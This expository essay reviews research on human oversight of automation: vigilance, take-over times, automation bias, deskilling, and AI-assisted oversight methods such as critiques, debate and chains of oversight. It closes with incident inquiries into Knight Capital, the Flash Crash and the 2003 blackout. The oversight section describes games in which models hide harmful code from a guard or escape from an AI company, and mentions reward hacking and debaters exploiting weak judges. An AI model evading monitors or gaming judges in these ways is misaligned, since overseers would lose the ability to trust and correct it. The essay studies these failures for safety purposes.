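A driver in a self-driving car may have to resume control within seconds. Researchers usually measure the take-over time, from the car's request until the driver steers, brakes or presses a button. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies, most of which used driving simulators, in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* gives an average of 2.72 seconds for 520 results from the literature, with a range of 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 76 metres in 2.72 seconds.

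According to *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, drivers took over sooner if the car alerted them by sound or vibration, if they weren't holding a device or looking at another task, and if they had already been through a take-over in the same experiment. They also reacted faster when the situation was more urgent. Part of the delay is therefore voluntary (a driver who has twenty seconds may finish reading her message first), so the average doesn't show how fast people could react if they had to.

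Average takeover times hide the slowest drivers, who matter most for safety. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that their meta-analysis used averages, while collisions happen to the outliers. They add that it measured how quickly drivers took over but not how well.

A driver can touch the controls of an automated car before she knows what is happening. In *How Does Approaching a Lead Vehicle and Monitoring Request Affect Drivers’ Takeover*, a simulator study, between 18% and 26% of participants took over before looking back at the road. Their take-over times looked good even though they were not yet watching the traffic. When the car had asked them beforehand to start monitoring, fewer than 2.6% took over before looking.

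Drivers taking over from an automated system need much longer to regain an understanding of the situation than to press a pedal. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites one study in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning but most safely with seven, and another in which their awareness of the situation was best with 16 to 30 seconds. In a simulator experiment by Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds before their steering settled. These longer times are often the relevant ones for measuring an overseer's delay, because a fast response to a misunderstood situation may make it worse.

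Cars on the road may give far less warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two real vehicles in situations beyond the limits of their automation. One issued its takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before leaving its lane, and the other an average of 0.47 seconds. A driver can't count on reacting to such a request in time, so she has to watch the road continuously, as people had to watch for signals in Mackworth's task.

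### Accepting the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). They had 80 students perform a simple simulated flight task, which involved tracking a target, watching gauges and responding to certain events. Half of the students also had a computer that announced events and recommended actions. The students knew that the computer was usually right but the gauges always were.

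Students using the computer missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed only 3% of the same events. These were errors of omission. Students using the computer also made errors of commission, following its bad advice in about 65% of the cases where the gauges contradicted it. The evidence on omission is stronger because the group without the computer provides a comparison. The 65% has no such comparison, since that group received no advice to follow.

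Professionals make these errors too. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites error rates of around 55% among professional pilots in simulators, even though the pilots had the information they needed to catch the errors. It doesn't name the study, but the figure matches the rate of omission errors that Mosier and colleagues reported in 1998 for 25 airline pilots.

Recent experiments have people monitor advice from AI instead of gauges. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI, and asked them to diagnose the cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. The doctors could consult other sources and could ignore the AI. For half of them, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. These doctors averaged 73% on their diagnoses, compared with 85% for those who got unaltered advice.

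Experience gives some protection against wrong suggestions from automated systems. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists classified about 20% of the images correctly, and the very experienced ones about 45%. When it was correct, both groups classified about 80% correctly.

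People also check AI suggestions less well when objecting takes effort. Jacob Beck and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 2,784 participants and required some of them to correct any AI suggestion they marked as wrong. This requirement made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it.

In both medical experiments the AI was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. If errors had been as rare as they are in a good product, the doctors might have caught an even smaller share of them.

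### How many machines one person can supervise

Researchers who study human–robot teams use a measure called fan-out, the number of robots one person can keep working. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed it in 2003. It depends on the neglect time NT, which is how long a robot can work alone before its performance becomes unacceptable, and the interaction time IT, which is how long the person needs to get it working well again:

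fan-out = NT/IT + 1

Suppose a warehouse robot can work alone for ten minutes (its neglect time) and then needs two minutes of help. While it works, its supervisor has time to help five others, so her fan-out, the number of robots she can supervise, is 10/2 + 1 = 6. If she also needs a minute to remember what each robot was doing, every intervention takes three minutes and the fan-out falls to 4.3. Doubling the neglect time to twenty minutes would then raise it to 7.7.

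The formula assumes that the robots take turns needing help at even intervals, but two may need it at once, and then one has to wait. If the ten minutes and the two minutes are averages of randomly varying (exponential) times, a supervisor with six robots is busy 81% of the time, and a robot waits almost three minutes for help to start. On average, about two of the six robots are out of action, while the formula predicts one.

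Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell (2008) added such waits to the formula for people who supervise several drones, which cut the predicted number of drones per person by up to 67%. The main cause was loss of situation awareness, with operators failing to notice that a drone needed them. Fan-out therefore depends partly on vigilance. One person could seemingly supervise a huge number of robots that can each work alone for a day, but only if something reliably tells her which one has gone wrong.

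### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained how these problems are connected in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), years before most of the experiments. She argued that designers automate a process because they regard people as unreliable, but leave people the tasks they don't know how to automate. The operator must then check that the automatic system is working and take over when it isn't.

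Citing Mackworth, Lisanne Bainbridge noted in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Taking over control is also difficult, because an operator needs to know what the process has been doing. Operators in the plants she knew came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but they don't have that time when a fault appears suddenly.

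The machine's competence makes both jobs harder. If designers chose a computer because it decides faster or considers more factors than a person, the operator can't check its decisions as it makes them. She can only judge whether the results look acceptable. An automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it. By the time the controller can no longer compensate and she sees something unusual, the fault may be serious.

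Operators lose skill when a machine does the routine work they would otherwise have practised on. Yet they need more skill than before, because the cases that still reach them are the unusual ones. Bainbridge argued that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need intervention, may require the greatest investment in training people.

Her paper offers an explanation and little new data, but its predictions fit the later experiments well. People who monitor more reliable machines see fewer failures, so they expect fewer and get less practice. A more reliable machine can still be safer overall. If a machine makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases and its monitor misses 7% of them, seven get through. If a better machine makes ten errors in as many cases and its monitor misses half, five get through. The tenfold drop in the machine's errors reduces the number that get through by less than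 a third.

### Measured loss of skill

A Polish study gives some of the most direct evidence that using AI erodes people's skills. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed on 1,443 patients without AI, before and after their clinics introduced an AI tool that points out growths. The share of examinations in which the doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the fall.

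Pilots seem to lose some skills and keep others. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation switched off. Their hand-flying was mostly intact, even though many rarely practised it. They had more trouble with thinking tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. An overseer needs these skills to notice and understand a fault.

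Newcomers may never acquire the skill. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, and those without one scored 67%. The quiz came straight after a single task, so it can't show whether the gap would last. The World Economic Forum essay contains a similar prediction about lawyers who only review AI drafts, but no measurements of them.

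### Training, planted cases and other remedies

In a follow-up experiment (2000), Skitka and colleagues taught participants about automation bias before the flight task. The trained participants made fewer errors of commission but no fewer errors of omission. This makes sense, since people can doubt a recommendation but have nothing to doubt when the computer gives none. Adding a second crew member reduced neither kind of error.

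Many attempts to improve the search for rare targets have failed, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Showing people which parts of an image they hadn't looked at made no difference. Filming participants improved their detection overall, but the gap between rare and common targets remained. Having two people search has produced mixed results.

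Planted test cases have worked better. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls in 250 images, 10% of which contained one. In one version, the researchers added 50 images that all had a T and told students afterwards whether they had found it. Students found more of the real targets in this version, and their false alarm rate stayed below 2.2%. The added images raised the share containing a T to a quarter, and later experiments suggested that seeing targets more often helped students more than the feedback did.

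The benefit depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones. When students searched for both Ts and Os, they improved more on the letter that appeared more often in the planted images. An office that plants copies of last year's mistakes may therefore train its reviewers to find those mistakes in particular. Its test results will also overstate how well reviewers catch new kinds of errors.

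Airports already project images of fictitious weapons into scans of real bags, mainly to train screeners and measure their performance. In medicine, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases didn't improve sensitivity over having two people read each image. Double reading takes far more time, so planted cases could still be useful where an employer can't afford a second reader.

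Too much or too little work can harm monitoring. Raja Parasuraman and colleagues (1993) found that people overlooked automation failures when they also had to steer and manage fuel, but caught nearly all of them when monitoring was their only task. But those sessions were fairly short, and Mackworth's participants also had only one task. Removing all other duties may therefore improve monitoring for half an hour and then make it worse.

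### From students to professionals

Missing a T has no consequences for a student, unlike missing an alarm, which may kill a pilot. Professionals also have years of practice. In an experiment described in *Vigilance and Target Detection*, several hundred practice trials made detection almost automatic, after which performance no longer declined during the watch. Short experiments on beginners may therefore exaggerate how quickly a trained monitor's performance declines.

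Laboratory displays are also much simpler than control rooms, and it isn't clear which way this biases the results. The same chapter reports that when people monitored three displays at once, their performance declined from the first signal. In other experiments with 6 to 36 sources of signals, performance hardly declined over several hours, though people missed many signals throughout.

In other respects, experiments probably overstate how well people monitor automated systems. Participants know that researchers are watching them, and most expect something to go wrong. No laboratory has tested someone who had monitored a machine for ten years without a failure. Most of the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined used targets that appeared in 2% to 5% of images, whereas the rate of breast cancer in Australia is about 0.1%.

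Take-overs on real roads can be faster than those in simulators. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* calculates an average take-over time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 cases that four manufacturers reported. But those drivers were probably professional testers who were watching for problems, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly an owner who is reading email would take over.

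A single session also can't show how people's motivation changes over time. Faas and colleagues followed tutors who reviewed an AI learning assistant for three months and came to dislike how repetitive the work was. A new filter for choosing conversations made the work more interesting, and the tutors liked being able to share cases with one another, but they remained unsure whether their corrections made any difference to the assistant or its students.

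## Experiments on people who supervise AI with the help of AI

If people can't check every decision an automated system makes, a second machine could check the first and give people a summary. In SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall. It's time for AI to oversee AI* (2026), Emre Kazim argues that AI should monitor AI at machine speed, while people set the rules and decide when a system must stop. Kazim co-founded a company that sells such tools. In theory, this is a form of cascade control in which a machine runs the fast inner loop and a person runs the slower outer one.

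Researchers have mostly tested a related idea, scalable oversight, in which a weaker supervisor uses AI to judge the work of a stronger system. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, uses the term "amplified oversight" instead, because "scalable" may also refer to checking large numbers of cases. Most of the experiments involve hard questions, so they address an overseer's lack of understanding more than a lack of time.

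### Critiques written by AI

In the simplest arrangement, one AI system does a task, a second lists the faults it finds in the result, and a person reads both before judging. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to criticise summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some in summaries that other people had written to be misleading.

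OpenAI later applied the method to computer code, as McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) report in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. On code with naturally occurring AI errors, evaluators preferred the AI's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The AI caught more bugs than paid contractors, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who worked with the AI caught about as many bugs as the AI alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, so they helped mainly by removing false alarms.

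A person with AI help can also do worse than the AI alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four questions each, on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Every question had two possible answers, and an older OpenAI model was right on three of the four. Participants knew that the model was usually right and could question it before deciding. They spent about seven minutes on each question and got 71% right, up from 55% on their own. Accepting the model's first answer every time would have got them 75%.

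Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They did better than the others when the model was wrong, but no better overall. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people and AI together had beaten either alone. They think its participants succeeded partly because they knew things the model didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

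### Sending people the doubtful cases

Jain and colleagues divided the work between AI and people. They took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini and checked whether each was accurate, as follows:

1. An AI fact-checker searches the web and rates the sentence. It does this 50 times.
2. The most common rating becomes its verdict, and the share of valid runs that agree becomes its confidence.
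3. If its confidence is above 62%, the verdict stands. Otherwise several people rate the sentence and the majority decides.

| Who rated the sentences | Correct |
|---|---|
| People alone, by majority | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people on the doubtful sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people shown the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

People rated only 280 sentences. Without help, they were right on 71.3% of them, while the AI was right on 60.5%. In the best arrangement, about 168 errors remained, including about 125 in sentences that no person looked at because the AI was confident.

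People benefited most when they saw the web pages and quotations the AI had found but not its verdict. When they also saw its reasoning and verdict, they tended to follow the verdict even when it was wrong, which is called automation bias. The benefit faded with practice. In a later round, people working alone rated 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first. Seeing the evidence in that round no longer improved ratings of the doubtful sentences, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made those ratings worse.

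### Debate before a judge

In debate, as Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018, two equally capable AI systems defend opposing answers to a question. They argue for several rounds and can attack each other's claims. A judge who knows less than they do then picks the winner. The method relies on lies being easier to refute than to tell convincingly. Researchers often compare it with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer, which may be wrong.

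Early results on debate were mixed, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped weaker judges if the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. The same year, Kenton and colleagues found that without a hidden text, judges who used debate didn't consistently do better than judges who simply answered the question.

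Carro and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people, using debates between two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5 about ten little-known developments in science and technology. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the one they judged. Reading a debate raised the share of correct answers from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consulting a single adviser left it at about half. Debate therefore corrected some false beliefs, but the result was only 7.6 percentage points better than guessing. When the researchers combined several people's votes and gave confident judges more weight, the score reached 65.3%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19, where debate raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points and a single adviser lowered it by 1.3.

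Debate can keep pace with machines only if the judge is an AI. In the tests by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's score from 85% to 90% but lowered the score of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. These results don't show that people make better judges, because most of the large models answered more than 84% of the questions correctly before any debate and so had less to gain. In the COVID-19 study, AI judges that imitated particular kinds of people scored 78.5% after a debate, while the human judges scored 70.1%.

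Persuasive tricks work on human judges even when an opponent can answer them. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) had 369 people read AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing of the case. These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The researchers kept only debates in which the trick had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so a trick chosen at random would probably have a smaller effect. But an AI system trained to win debates would also tend to keep the tricks that work.

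Developers can also use debate to train models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one AI player solves a problem, another criticises the solution, and a judge decides. Carro and colleagues describe this work as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. They also cite a study in which debaters trained with a weak AI judge learned to exploit its mistakes.

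### Chains of supervisors

In a chain of oversight, a trusted AI system checks a somewhat stronger one, which, if it passes, checks a stronger one still. The chain is meant to let people oversee systems far beyond any human's ability to judge. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often such a chain would succeed. In its experiments, language models played four games in which a guard tries to catch or stop an opponent. In one game, the opponent hides a harmful function in a computer program and the guard inspects the code.

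The researchers gave each model Elo ratings, the kind used in chess. A guard with rating G beats an opponent with rating H with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give the guard a 50% chance, while an opponent 400 points stronger leaves it with 9%.

Suppose a guard has to supervise a system 800 points above it in general ability. The game favours guards by 400 points, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game for both sides, so a guard that checks the strong system directly is still 400 points behind. Intermediate systems make each step smaller, but every step has to succeed.

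| Steps | Gap in ability at each step | Chance of success at each step | Chance that the whole chain holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |

The best number of steps here is four, and the chain still succeeds only one time in three. Without the 400-point advantage, the best option would be a single direct check, which would succeed only 1% of the time.

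Using the ratings they measured, Engels and colleagues predict that with a gap of 400 points, the best chain would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% in the code game and 9.4% in a simulated escape from an AI company. The debate figure is close to chance, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. Extra general ability helped guards more than opponents in every game except the code game, where it helped opponents more.

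These predictions are rough. The models in the study differed by at most 274 points, so predictions for a gap of 400 are extrapolations. The calculation also multiplies the chances of success at each step, which is correct only if a weakness that one guard missed is no more likely to get past the next.

### How much human time these methods save

These experiments mostly measure whether people judge correctly when they have time to think. An overseer also has to judge quickly if the system is fast, and thousands of times if it is busy. Recchia and colleagues excluded anyone who averaged less than two minutes per question, and Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who read a debate faster than 400 words a minute. These exclusions make sense in a study of judgement, but in an office with a long queue, many reviewers will work that fast.

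The gains in accuracy can take a lot of work. In the study by Jain and colleagues, people who saw the AI's evidence made about 15 ratings an hour. At six ratings per sentence, the 280 doubtful sentences would take about 112 hours. The final result had about 68 fewer errors than the AI alone, so removing each error would take more than an hour and a half of human work.

Courts issue default judgments against people who never responded to a claim, and reviewers have to check that each case meets the legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers with an AI assistant spent over 25% less time on each requirement and were 6% more accurate. If each case took 25% less time, a reviewer who checks 120 cases a day could check 160, and an office with 10,000 decisions a day would need 63 reviewers instead of 84. A saving of that size wouldn't help anyone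 keep up with software that places an order every second.

Larger savings are hard to achieve while a person reads everything. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) examined a workflow from GDPval, a test of AI on professional tasks. A person reviews every output in this workflow, and review time alone limits the speed-up from GPT-5 to 3.6 times. This implies that reviewing an output takes about 28% as long as doing the task by hand, so even an instantaneous model could not exceed the limit. Lijo also counts the errors that reviewers miss, because reviewers who trust the AI too much lose more time later than they save at first.

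An office can save more by reviewing only some of the cases. *READY or Not* (2026) treats human supervision as a cost to measure alongside a system's reliability. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites that paper's comparison of two systems whose accuracy without supervision differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one system needed people to review 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%. At 10,000 cases a day and 120 per reviewer, the first would need 33 reviewers and the second 25. A buyer who compared only accuracy would have missed this difference in staffing.

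*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) offers a more hopeful theoretical result. It calculates how many bits of a debate's transcript a judge has to inspect to reach the right decision, and finds that very few are enough even for complex problems. But the calculation doesn't include the time a person needs to understand what they read, which may be an hour for one crucial line.

### Who checks the checker

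An AI that checks another AI can also be wrong, so it needs a checker too, and so does that checker. *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, an opinion piece on the EU forum Futurium, adds that the checker and the system it checks are often the same model with different instructions, or were trained on overlapping data, so they may have the same blind spots. Several studies support this part of the piece.

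*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Adding more checkers therefore helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested ten AI judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.21, and calculated that they provided about as much information together as 3.5 independent judges. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three judges scored 89.61%, and the best single judge scored 89.55%. Using a different type of checker may not solve this. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), ordinary language models repeated nearly all the confident errors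 of a cheaper and faster type of AI judge.

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a day, of which 100 are wrong, and each of two checkers misses a share q of the errors. If ρ is the correlation between their misses, both miss a given error with probability

q² + ρ × q × (1 − q)

With q at 10%, the number of errors that get past both checkers each day is as follows.

| Correlation | Errors that get through |
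|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.21 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 10 |

At a correlation of one, the second checker adds nothing.

The usual reply to the regress is that it can stop with a person, who doesn't have to match the checker's speed and only has to find out how reliable it is before its reliability changes. Suppose the office has one AI checker, which catches 90 of the 100 errors each day and passes ten. Each day a reviewer examines 120 cases chosen at random from those it passed. In 100 working days she sees 12,000 cases, about 12 of them wrong. If she recognises 80% of errors, including the kind the checker misses, she finds about ten. From this she can correctly estimate that the checker misses about ten errors a day.

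Now suppose she and the checker tend to miss the same errors, such as an invented but plausible legal citation. She still recognises 80% of errors in general, but only 10% of those the checker missed. Over the 100 days she finds about one of these, and concludes that the checker misses about one a day. A larger sample would make her more confident in this wrong estimate without correcting it.

There is some evidence that people's errors differ from an AI's. On the doubtful sentences in the study by Jain and colleagues, people without help were right 71.3% of the time where the AI was right and 61.5% where it was wrong, so their errors were only weakly related to the AI's. Showing them the AI's reasoning and verdict lowered their accuracy where the AI was wrong, which made their errors more like the AI's. An auditor should therefore judge each case before seeing the AI's verdict.

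Even an independent audit may be too slow if the checker suddenly gets worse. Suppose an update makes it miss 50 errors a day instead of ten. The reviewer would then find an error about every two days instead of every ten, and might take a week to become suspicious. By then, about 250 wrong decisions would have gone out. If the office tested the checker on 100 known errors after each update, it would learn the same day that the checker had missed about 50 instead of ten. But this works only for kinds of error that somebody has already recognised.

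## Accidents in systems that act within seconds

The reviewers in those experiments had minutes to think about each case, but people who supervise share trading, power grids or air defences may have seconds. Official inquiries into failures of these systems show that there may be an hour or more when somebody could prevent an accident before the fast part begins.

### Knight Capital's unread warnings

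Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, lost over $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a fault in its order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old program in the router, Power Peg, had originally counted the shares traded so that it would stop when an order was complete. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003, moved the counting function in 2005 and never retested the program.

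In July 2012, a technician installed new software on seven of the eight servers that ran Knight Capital's order router, but missed the eighth. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on an old program called Power Peg, which was still on the eighth server. Orders meant for the new software started Power Peg there, and it kept trading because it no longer counted the shares it had already traded. While processing 212 small customer orders, the router made 4 million trades, for a total of 397 million shares.

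| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| The fault began | Late July, when the technician missed a server |
| People could have known | 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when the first warning email arrived |
| They knew | 9:30 a.m., when senior staff saw huge positions but not their cause |
| They acted | After 9:30, with a repair that made things worse |
| What stopped it | Knight stopped the orders at about 10:15 |

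Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The SEC thought that monitoring them could have prevented the loss. That is easier to see in hindsight, because anyone monitoring the emails would also have had to pick out the important ones from the morning's other messages.

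Once trading began, the main monitoring screen was little help because it showed positions without their limits, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. Staff wrongly suspected the new software and quickly removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This started Power Peg on those servers too, which did more harm than waiting would have.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but had not linked the limit to anything that could block orders. The firm built up about $6.65 billion of positions in 45 minutes, an average of roughly $2.5 million a second. An automatic control set at that limit would have stopped the router almost at once. Knight already used such a control for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

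Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used test data in the live market. It fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under a rule that requires brokers to control such risks.

### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell more than 5% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Two regulators, the SEC and the CFTC (which oversees futures trading), investigated. Much of their account concerns the E-mini, a futures contract that lets traders buy or sell exposure to the S&P 500 share index in a single trade.

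| Stage | Time (p.m.) |
|---|---|
| The fault began | 2:32, when a program began a very large sale of E-minis |
| People could have known | About 2:41, when the fall in prices steepened |
| They knew | Within minutes that prices were collapsing, but not why |
| They acted | About 2:45, when some trading firms withdrew |
| What stopped it | An automatic pause in E-mini trading at 2:45:28, though some shares kept falling until about 3:00 |

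The CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) describes a feedback loop between the selling program and other traders' computers:

1. The program sold 9% of the number of contracts that had changed hands in the previous minute, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders, whose computers hold contracts only briefly, bought many of them and soon began selling them to one another.
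3. This raised the volume of trading, so the program sold faster.

A hypothetical example shows how such a loop can run away. Suppose other business accounts for 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands m times. If the program sold s contracts in the last minute, it now sells

0.09 × (10,000 + m × s)

Its sales settle at about 989 contracts a minute when m is 1 and at 9,000 when m is 10. When m is above about 11, they grow without limit, even though demand from buyers outside the loop has not increased.

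Stop-loss orders could have added a second loop. These are instructions to sell when a price falls to a certain level, so each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. To prevent this, the futures exchange paused trading if the next trades would set off a chain of stop-loss orders and move the E-mini price more than six points. On 6 May the pause lasted five seconds, and the price then rose.

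The five-second pause was too short for a person to work out what was happening, but it interrupted both loops and gave buyers' computers time to send new orders. The SEC and CFTC (2010) date the start of the rebound to the pause. The large seller kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising, so the recovery didn't depend on that seller stopping. But one recovery can't prove that the pause caused it. According to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the same mechanism had paused trading several times during the financial crisis of autumn 2008. Comparing those falls with similar ones that had no pause would be a better test.

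The cause of the crash is also disputed. In 2015, American prosecutors accused a London trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to it with large orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year to fraud and to placing such orders.

Exchanges had no shared mechanism for slowing trading in individual shares. About 86% of securities stayed within 10% of their 2:40 price, but others fell much further, some to one cent. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in volatile shares, but other exchanges did not. Some traders told the regulators that this made the falls worse by sending sell orders to places with few buyers. Others thought it helped by giving buyers time to gather on the New York exchange.

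### Whether trading halts calm or hasten selling

Later that May, the SEC described plans for all exchanges to pause trading in a share at the same time. Under the current version of the rule, exchanges reject trades outside a band around the share's average price over the previous five minutes. For large companies, the band is usually 5% either way. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

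Under a separate market-wide rule, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. These two halts apply only before 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% closes the market for the rest of the day.

Supporters of trading halts expect them to give buyers time to notice low prices and bring in money. Critics expect a magnet effect, in which traders who fear being unable to sell during a halt rush to sell before it. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Hui Chen and colleagues modelled this mathematically and found that a halt rule can make prices more volatile near the threshold and more likely to reach it.

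A Chinese rule that took effect on 4 January 2016 stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. Both halts occurred that day. On 7 January they closed the market within half an hour of its opening, and the regulator suspended the rule that evening. Because the two thresholds were so close, anyone still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to sell as soon as trading resumed. Prices might have fallen on those days anyway, but the speed of the fall after the first halt fits the critics' account that such rules can encourage selling.

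The American market-wide halt was triggered on four days in March 2020. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that it had calmed the market and done no harm. The group was partly judging its own members' rule, and nobody could observe what would have happened on those days without the halts. Its conclusion is still plausible because the American thresholds for successive halts are six and seven percentage points apart.

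Halting trading in individual shares can disrupt the pricing of funds that own them, because dealers struggle to work out what a fund is worth when some of its holdings aren't trading. The fund's price may then drift away from the value of its holdings. There were 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds on 24 August 2015, according to the SEC's staff. The five-second pause in 2010 was simpler because it stopped all trading in a single contract that was sold on only one exchange.

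### The North American blackout of 2003

On 14 August 2003, 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power. The trouble started in the power company FirstEnergy's network in Ohio and took nearly two hours to become unstoppable.

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| The fault began | 14:14, when FirstEnergy's alarm software failed |
| People could have known | From 15:05, as power lines failed and other companies telephoned |
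| They knew | About 15:42, when operators realised that their alarms weren't working |
| They acted | No effective action before the cascade |
| What stopped it | The network broke into separate parts by about 16:13 |

The first major line failed at 15:05:41, when it sagged into a tree. Two more followed, and each failure pushed more current through the remaining lines. Operators usually learned of such failures from alarms, so when none sounded, the system seemed normal to them. Investigators reported that FirstEnergy "did not recognize or understand the deteriorating condition of its system", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*.

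The operators had time to prevent the wider blackout by cutting power to part of the Cleveland area before about 16:06, when the Sammis-Star line failed. An hour would have been enough for operators who understood their situation. Shepard (2003), in *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault*, identifies the loss of that line as the trigger for the cascade, because it closed a main route for power into northern Ohio.

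Automatic protection helped spread the failure. A relay protects a line from damage by disconnecting it when the relay's readings indicate a short circuit. On the Sammis-Star line, heavy current and low voltage produced readings like those of a distant short circuit, so the relay disconnected the line although it was still working. Other relays did the same as the overload shifted to other lines, and most of the cascade was over within minutes.

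The software failure alone did not cause the blackout. BTW Media argues that blaming the alarms hides a longer chain of failures in planning, maintenance and coordination. NERC, the industry's reliability council, makes the same point in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) and does not blame the tree either, because people were responsible for trimming it. Working alarms would probably have given the operators their best chance to intervene, but they would not have needed to intervene if the tree had been trimmed. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004), which led the official inquiry, concluded that people could have prevented the blackout, and it called for mandatory reliability rules.

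### Cutting off customers automatically

Load shedding means disconnecting some customers to keep the rest of a grid running. Engineers automate it because a grid that loses too much generation may collapse before anyone can decide whom to disconnect.

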